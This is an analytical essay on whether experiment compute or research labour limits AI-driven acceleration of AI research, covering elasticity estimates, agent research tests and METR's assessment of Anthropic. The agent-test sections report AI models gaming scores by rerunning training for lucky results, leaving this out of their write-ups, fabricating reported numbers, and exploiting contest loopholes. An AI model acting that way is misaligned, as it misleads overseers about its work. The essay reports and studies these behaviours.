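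For the companies Whitfill and Wu studied, computing similarly got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Which of the two estimates to use therefore depends on what researchers need to test an idea, and the spending data can't show this.

### An assumed ratio

Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took it to be a third of the total estimated training compute of each company's known models. They chose a third because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied the same fraction to every company and year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the estimate for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong as a result.

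The regression for near-frontier experiments holds training compute constant, and research compute is a fixed third of training compute, so research compute drops out. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means only that, at a given level of training compute, a company's headcount hardly varied with the price of staff relative to the price of computing. This is weak evidence that researchers can't replace experiments.

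Whitfill and Wu argue against the raw-compute version by adding training compute to the regression. If that version were correct, σ should not change, but it falls from 2.58 to about zero. However, any error in a company's estimated training compute enters both sides of the regression, which would lower σ even if the raw-compute version were correct.

#### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

Epoch AI has examined the figures behind the assumption that research compute is one third of training compute. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on running models for users and $1 billion on research compute. But the research figure spreads the cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which raises research compute to $2 billion and the ratio to two thirds. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how it separates research from training,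 so Epoch combined them into $5 billion for research and development.

About a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending went to the final training runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. For each dollar spent on final training, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research and development compute, Z.ai seven and MiniMax a little over three.

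Wu also co-authored the σ estimates, and these later figures undermine the assumption that every company has the same ratio. One possible explanation is that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai doesn't, and the estimates for all three companies have wide margins of error.

An error in the assumed ratio of research to training compute affects the raw-compute estimate only if the ratio is wrong by a factor that changes over time. For example, if wages rose tenfold relative to the price of computing over the period, σ would be 3.6 instead of 2.6 if the true ratio also rose tenfold, and 1.6 if it fell tenfold.

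#### Other weaknesses

DeepMind's accounts include its total staff costs up to 2023, and OpenAI's include them for 2016 to 2018. For the other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Their staff numbers include people in operations and product teams. If the research share of staff shrank as these companies began selling products, computing per researcher grew faster than the data show, and the raw-compute estimate of σ is too low.

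Wages and computing may also rise together for reasons unrelated to substitution. If researchers learn to use chips better, a company may pay them more and buy more chips. To avoid this problem, Whitfill and Wu used only the wage variation explained by local pay for skilled workers, which should have little effect on how AI research works. The estimates became 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments, so this problem doesn't explain the gap between them.

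The most troubling result is the σ of 0.89 in the last row of the table. Whitfill and Wu call their estimates qualitatively similar after this change, but calculating compute prices differently lowered σ from a value that implies strong substitution to one statistically indistinguishable from 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. With only four companies, the standard errors are probably too small as well. The raw-compute data are better evidence against a σ far below 1 than for a σ as high as 2.58.

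### How much weight labour deserves

If σ is 1, the outcome depends on the weight given to labour. A hundred times the labour speeds up progress 40-fold if the weight is 0.8, but only about threefold if it is 0.25. If a company divides its research budget efficiently between labour and computing, labour's share of the budget will equal its weight, so we can also estimate the weight from spending data.

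In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) set labour's weight at 0.8 because payroll makes up about 80 percent of value added in the American research and development industry. They combined official data on computers and computer scientists in a Cobb-Douglas function and compared the result with five decades of AI papers, patents and test scores. Computing doubled about every two years. Raising it to the power 0.2 gives a doubling every ten years, which is how fast papers and patents grew.

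The model fits the data well, given that its weights came from another source, but the fit is weak evidence about σ. Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that σ is 1, and almost any smoothly growing formula will fit smoothly growing data fairly well. Compute's growth alone accounts for the ten-year doubling, so once growth in the number of researchers is included, the model predicts that papers and patents will grow faster than that. Both mostly fell below its predictions in the last decade. Scores on machine-learning tests doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the model implies. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing grew, though their model held it constant.

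AI companies' budgets imply a much smaller weight for labour. The shares below come from a spending breakdown by Epoch AI. Each is staff costs divided by the sum of staff costs and spending on research and development compute.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Staff | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | 41% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
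| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |

These estimates of labour's share are rough. Including staff who do no research makes the share too high, while including final training runs in compute makes it too low. Anthropic's numbers come from press reports of optimistic projections near the end of the year. Even so, labour's share is far below 80 percent and also below the equal weights used in many forecasts. A Cobb-Douglas function with fixed weights fits these companies poorly over time, because in Whitfill and Wu's data wages took a shrinking share of spending as computing got cheaper.

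#### A model without researchers

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, leave labour out of their model. They model METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experiment compute. That assumption rules out runaway progress from software alone. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of horizons. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, AI systems would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

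Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes labour, with a weight of 0.67 estimated for OpenAI. In that version, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Including labour makes so little difference because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, and because compute counts twice, in experiments and in training the final model.

Adding AI researchers in large numbers would change that result. Suppose compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year. With the same weights, research labour would have to grow 6.7-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep horizons growing at the old pace. A company could hardly hire people that fast, but it might add AI researchers at that rate. However, the calculation assumes σ = 1, and at a lower σ the extra labour would help less and less.

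The model with compute as the only input already looks doubtful. OpenAI's compute had been growing at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons, which doubled about every seven months. METR reported in November 2026 that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year, which is no faster than before.

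### How scarce AI experiments are

The supply of computing grows, unlike the time available each year on an accelerator or telescope. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth in 2023 was about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

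Whether experiments are getting scarcer depends on how large they have to be. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the computing needed for a full-scale test is growing faster than the supply of chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about 3.5-fold a year, with a margin of error from 2-fold to 37-fold. Combining these rates gives the yearly change in how many tests researchers could run if experiments kept a constant share of the computing.

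| Size of each test | All newly sold AI chips | A company whose computing grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of computing | × 2.5 | × 4 |
| Enough to reach a fixed level of performance | × 9 | × 14 |
| As large as the leading training runs | × 0.5 | × 0.8 |

The performance row reflects Davidson's view of what counts as an experiment, and the full-scale row reflects the sceptics' view. After three years, new chips could run nearly 700 times as many tests at a fixed level of performance, but only an eighth as many at full scale. A company can avoid the decline at full scale if it stops enlarging its biggest model. Tests at a fixed level of performance also have a weakness, because they use outdated models.

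Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Assuming 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2, the run cost about $350 million. OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on other research and development compute in 2024, which would have paid for about 13 more full-scale tests of that size, but in practice it went to many smaller experiments and other work. Thirteen a year is few for a company with thousands of employees, although if a run a thousandth of the size is good enough, OpenAI could have afforded 13,000.

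The largest companies can increase their computing faster than the chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing probably still goes to uses other than leading models, but the total supply would eventually have to grow faster for these companies to keep scaling up. It adds that the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. OODA Loop reports that OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on computing for research in 2028. If that figure counts the same things as the $5 billion for 2024, OpenAI's spending would grow about 2.2-fold a year over that period, slower than its current pace.

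AI chips' capacity to supply research labour is growing faster than their capacity to run experiments. *Data Insights* estimates that in one year the total computing power of AI chips grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. If companies kept the same split of chips between agents and experiments, and the models didn't improve, there would be about 1.8 times as much AI labour per experiment after one year.

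## Tests of AI agents that do research on a fixed computing budget

The spending data come from years when people did nearly all the research at AI companies, so they can't show what happens once research labour is almost free. A test of an AI agent can come closer to that situation. The tester sets a research problem and a budget for experiments, and the agent can read, think and write code around the clock for a few dollars an hour. If the project fails, a shortage of working hours is unlikely to be the reason.

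How an agent uses its budget gives a clue to why it did poorly. An agent that runs out of computing while its results are still improving needed more experiments. An agent that stops with computing left, or does no better with a larger budget, either never tried a good idea or tried one and misjudged the result.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Owen described in October 2026, tests whether a model can invent a new method of post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on one AI chip and no internet access. That much computing would cost $4,500 to $9,000 at $1.50 to $3 an hour, Epoch's price range for the chips that trained GPT-4.5. The models had to beat a strong existing method. Owen compared their results with Self-Distillation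 Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO comes from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeated runs. After correcting for both, Owen estimated 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

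Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good by luck. Both noted this in their reasoning, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Anyone relying on the write-ups would have thought both models had found something new.

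Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably read about SDPO during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results because it trusted its own faulty experiments. Even when Owen gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it fell short of the original score, so the models needed more than the idea.

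The InnovationEval results could reflect a shortage of experiments, because every model had the same budget and nobody knows how the models would have done with ten times as much. The standard is also high, since SDPO is a published success and many human teams with 3,000 chip-hours would presumably have found nothing as good.

### Open questions with no score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research questions where, unlike in InnovationEval, it could not measure how well it was doing. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike what it was built for. For each question,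 an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own thinking, and separate credits for experiments. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Despite the agents' work, both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

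The agents had enough money, spending just over a third of their budget on one question and about 40 percent on the other. They also started with reasonable ideas, and both human authors said that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents tested these hypotheses poorly, using small datasets that they had invented or picked by hand, and dropped a hypothesis when it failed one of these weak tests. The agent working on tables had discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never went back to them, though it had more than 100 hours left. In the terms of the section on statistics, the agents ran proxy tests with low validity and treated a failure on them as final.

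Criticism didn't help either. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later named, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. That run did reach a budget limit, but the limit was on thinking rather than experiments.

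The study rests on five attempts, counting two pilots, two main runs and this repeat. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. They released the reviews and logs, so others can check the verdict, and the scores were low enough that correcting for a good deal of bias would still not make the papers look publishable.

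#### Whether better chips help

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, ran many more and much cheaper trials. In their set-up, ResearchArena, three AI agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each. Each agent chose its own research question and had one graphics card for topics that needed one.

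An automatic reviewer that read only the finished papers gave the ones by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to a leading conference averaged 5.42. But this reviewer barely distinguishes good work from bad. It scored papers that the conference had accepted only 0.25 points higher than those it had rejected, while the gap in human reviewers' scores was 1.52. When reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, every agent's score fell, and Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

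Half of the papers had underpowered experiments, for example only one small dataset, or a single run when random variation made several necessary. Some papers reported numbers that didn't match the agent's own results, or described methods it hadn't used. This happened in 5 percent of papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31 percent of those by Claude Code and 77 percent of those by Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

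To test whether too little computing was causing underpowered experiments, Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on the eight topics that needed graphics cards, using Nvidia's much faster H100 chips. The average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and they concluded that compute is not the bottleneck.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Codex planned about six experiments per paper, the fewest of the three agents, and an agent that plans so few has little use for a faster chip. Nobody tested the upgrade with Kimi Code, which planned 13 experiments per paper and whose papers on these topics were underpowered 92 percent of the time. The size of the upgrade is also unclear, because the paper describes it as one H100 in one place and eight in another. The result does show that agents don't automatically turn spare computing into better experiments, as the unspent budgets in the study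 by Kirgis and colleagues also suggest.

Extra computing helps when each experiment returns a reliable score, as it did for the data-science agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues described. Their results don't show how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much from the model's memory of published solutions to the contests used to test it.

### Problems with a checkable score

AI agents have done their best research on problems where a computer can grade each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained the small model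 for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. It then read the other agents' results before trying again.

The agents' best method beat the untrained model on all ten behaviours, including on a test the agents never saw, and it kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the behaviours, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on their own ideas. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

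Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it scored. The researchers also proposed only about four ideas per behaviour, while the best agent method came from roughly 150 attempts. If both groups drew ideas from the same normal distribution, the best of four would typically lie 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 150 would lie 2.6 above it. The agents could therefore have won just by making more attempts.

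Originality mattered little in this test. For one of the ten behaviours, agreeing with the user, 98 percent of the agents' methods were variations on one technique from the literature. Across all ten, a wider range of methods was not associated with better scores. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Sharing results may have mattered more. On one behaviour, agents closed 23 percent of the gap to a perfect score when they could read each other's findings and 17 percent when they couldn't, though these were single runs and are only suggestive.

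The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score, as the models in InnovationEval did. In this case a second AI system caught the cheating, and the hidden test would have exposed a method that scored best only by luck.

#### Speed and optimisation tasks

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. METR's November update added tasks that take people far longer than its earlier ones, and some of the models' abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

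In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A trial on this task is one timed run of the script, so better research labour quickly produced better results. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest whose trials needed even less computing, in which three models tried to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy on one chip as fast as possible. Fable 5 took the record, but it also exploited loopholes in the rules.

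Even with plenty of feedback, agents run into diminishing returns. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, followed five models through 12 hours of work on 134 tasks and fitted their average score S after t hours to a curve:

S = S<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (t<sub>mid</sub>/t)^β)

S<sub>max</sub> is the score the model would approach with unlimited time, t<sub>mid</sub> is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how sharply the curve bends. For Opus 4.8 these are 0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93. Its score is 0.39 after 2 hours and 0.51 after 12, and if the curve held, another 12 hours would add only about 0.02. This is the CES ceiling with the inputs' roles reversed, since feedback grows while the quality of the labour stays fixed. Raising the ceiling takes a better model, because more hours only bring the same model closer to it.

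### What ran short in each test

| Test | One trial | Cost of a trial | Trials | What ran short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | A research project | 3,000 chip-hours, or $4,500–9,000 | One budget for each of two models new to the method | Good ideas, then judgement of results |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A paper on a set question | Up to $3,000 of model use, plus chips | 5 | Judgement of results |
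| ResearchArena | A paper on a topic | About $9 | 117 | Judgement, in designing and reporting experiments |
| Chen and colleagues | A half-hour training run | About $1 of chip time, plus model use | 1,601 | Experiments |

The last column is an interpretation of the evidence, and it is least certain for InnovationEval. For the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues, experiments are the best candidate for the limiting factor, because scores kept rising with more trials and human ideas added nothing. None of these labels fits METR's fine-tuning pilot well, since the improvement there came from a better model.

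None of the tests quite reproduces a field with abundant labour and scarce experiments. The search by Chen and colleagues is the furthest from it, because the agents cost at least four times as much as the training runs they planned, not counting the computing used for scoring. Five agents at $4 an hour each for 48 hours cost $960, while 150 half-hour training runs take 75 chip-hours, or about $110 to $225. The whole search still cost only about as much as one idea from a human researcher, who was paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours.

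The four tests also differ in both how much computing a trial takes and how reliable its score is, and these matter separately. ResearchArena's trials took little computing but had no dependable score, and its agents did badly. InnovationEval had a score, but the agents had to improve on a method that was already strong, whereas the small models in the alignment study had plenty of known remedies left to try. METR's broader results suggest that the score matters more. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Neither task needs much computing, so trials that take little computing are evidently not enough for models to do well.

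In one project where trials took little compute, the researchers could not keep up with the agents' output. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents that were told to make progress on a topic or a whole field. Within a few weeks, they had produced notes, drafts, proofs and code that the researchers expected to take months to review. The researchers doubted they could judge some of the results at all.

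Experiments can also become scarce on checkable problems when each trial takes longer. Chen and colleagues began to see this when they moved from small models to an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. To keep trials fast, they let the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, change only the training data, not the method. The agent made about 50 attempts in 60 hours. The best scored 65 percent on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

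They expect the more serious failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. At half an hour each, 150 trials on five chips take 15 hours. If each trial took three days, the same search would take three months. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which methods will work, so that agents run long experiments only on the most promising ones.

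## What researchers who use AI report and what company records show

Tests of AI agents hold computing power fixed and exclude human researchers. In practice, most researchers work alongside AI, and their employers can buy more equipment when it makes them faster. Evidence on their output therefore comes from researchers' accounts of their work, the figures companies record, and how fast the companies' models improve.

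Scientists in general report modest gains. The 637 American and British researchers whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed save about seven hours a week with AI. Someone who works 40 hours would have needed 47 without it, or 1.2 times as long. Codreanu told Gamble in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that he was surprised by how much time checking takes. Of the scientists who save time, 88 percent spend more than a tenth of the time saved verifying what the AI produced. In a laboratory science, verifying a prediction often means running the experiment, so time saved at the desk increases demand for experiments.

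Many of the scientists also have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and Codreanu suspects many of them are worth considering. But about half of the scientists said that AI encourages them to choose safer projects, so some of the backlog may be ideas that are easy to think of and of modest value.

### Staff polls at Anthropic

People at AI companies report much larger gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, staff answered on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

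Estimates of how much AI raises productivity depend on what people think they are estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which sets out Ryan Greenblatt's view, distinguishes several quantities called productivity. The most useful is labour uplift, which is how many times faster everyone would have to think, write, code and hold meetings without AI to match what they do with it. Another is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This figure is usually higher because people with AI take on tasks that would not have been worth doing by hand.

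In METR's (2026) survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but reported an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work, depending on the question. METR gives tentative reasons to think even these answers are too high.

Its main reason for caution is a 2025 experiment in which METR randomly chose which tasks open-source developers could use AI on. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that result and wouldn't apply at Anthropic. METR later tried to repeat the measurement, but too many developers were unwilling to work without AI, so self-reports are hard to replace for now.

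METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had cited as evidence that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A badly designed survey can therefore understate what AI can do as well as overstate it.

#### An estimate from lines of code

Company records don't depend on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

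Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated the labour uplift the figure would imply. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, AI helps only with coding, and coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The uplift hardly changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. Here σ measures substitution between these two kinds of labour, not between labour and experiments. At σ = 0.5, researchers would move time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times the code, and the uplift is 2.75. At σ = 2, they would spend 83 percent of their time coding, so AI need only have made it 4.8 times faster, and the uplift is 2.9.

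The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and if the same were true at Anthropic, Kwa's estimate would fall to about 2. Researchers also write programs they could do without, because writing them now takes minutes. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and notes that some colleagues disagree with the modelling. After Anthropic published the fourfold poll result, Greenblatt guessed about 1.55. Estimates for roughly the same period run from 1.5 to 4, and all of them describe labour, not how much faster Anthropic's models improved.

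### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR investigated that question inside the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use, but didn't test the unreleased models themselves. METR takes no payment for such work but accepts free use of the companies' models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

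METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which could remove anything that wasn't already public, redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the evidence an outsider would most want in order to judge whether experiments are scarce.

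The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by when most employees could use it, so unreleased models appear on the same timeline as public ones. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an estimate of about 1.7 times without the newest internal models.

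The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the later pace look fast. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the tests.

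In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR weighed all this together with the redacted evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. METR also calculated that one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, though Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR thinks it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

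This was faster than some informed observers had expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, Mowshowitz writes.

#### How much of it METR credits to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its tentative figure is 80 percent, which is a subjective judgement. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor.

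Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Labour had been the scarce input for those experiments. A company that removes this limit should see a burst of progress even if σ is low, but the burst should fade as its computers reach capacity.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders cannot tell whether it means that researchers need few extra experiments or that the company expects to have plenty of computing power.

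### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, because their labour is only one input. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the researcher speedup in three steps. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so progress is the sum of growth in the two. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of past progress to algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, it still contributes the other third, and algorithms have to supply the rest:

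2 = ⅓ + ⅔ × s, so s = 2.5

Here s is how many times faster algorithms must improve. If algorithmic improvements account for only half of progress, s is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If the two combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, and experiment compute stays on its old trend, speeding up progress by a factor of s takes s² times the labour. Doubling the speed takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times.

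This step depends heavily on σ. The table applies the CES formula with equal weights to the same question.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.6 | 7.5× | 40× | impossible |
| σ = 0.7 | 5.4× | 12× | 26× |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4× | 6.3× | 9× |
| σ = 2 | 3.3× | 4.7× | 6.1× |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour would not quite double the pace of algorithmic progress. So if METR is right about the doubling and AI labour caused most of it without extra experiments, strong complementarity is hard to defend. The result also depends on the weights given to labour and experiment compute. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3. He considers labour weights from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and the required uplift falls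 from 21 to 3.7 across that range.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40. The table gives the same figure for σ = 0.6 and s = 2.5. Greenblatt thought this far too high. METR's assessment half a year later supports him, unless uplift rose tenfold in the meantime or something other than labour contributed.

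Cotra's third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Months of fast progress use up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour than reaching it did. She raises her estimate to about 10 times, and calls it very uncertain.

The size of this correction depends on φ, the exponent for how past progress affects present progress. Suppose algorithms normally improve 3.5-fold a year, but for the past six months their doublings have come 2.5 times as often. They are now 2.6 times better than they would have been. If there is no penalty for parallel work, the uplift needed rises from 6.3 to about 9 when φ is 0.8, as in the chip industry, and to about 19 when φ is 0.4.

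Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported on Slack. This is weak support because METR treats those polls as very loose evidence and the calculation could have produced almost anything from 4 to 20. Without the third step, the two figures don't match especially well. Under equal weights, a twelvefold uplift would make algorithms improve 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.6 times as fast, near the top of METR's interval.

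An uplift of 10 also means more than having ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to researchers having ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved it.

### Whether experiment compute rose as well

Cotra assumes at every step that experiments grew no faster than before. Karthik Tadepalli disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but he points out that it did not rule out faster growth in research compute.

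He argues that a sensible company would have bought more experiment compute. With Greenblatt's weights, algorithmic progress is proportional to L^0.55 × E^0.45, where L is labour and E is experiment compute. The gain from one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/E)^0.55, so it depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI multiplies labour by K, an extra unit of compute becomes more valuable, and the company should keep adding compute until it has also multiplied compute by K. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

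On a logarithmic scale, AI labour accounts for 55 percent of that gain and compute for 45 percent. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 percent that METR credits to AI, which gives 44 percent to AI labour and 36 percent to compute. METR attributes the remaining 20 percent to other causes.

If compute rose along with labour, researchers would need an uplift of only 2.5 to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, compared with 5.3 under Greenblatt's formula if compute stayed on its old trend. A few months earlier, Kwa had inferred an uplift of 2.5 from lines of code.

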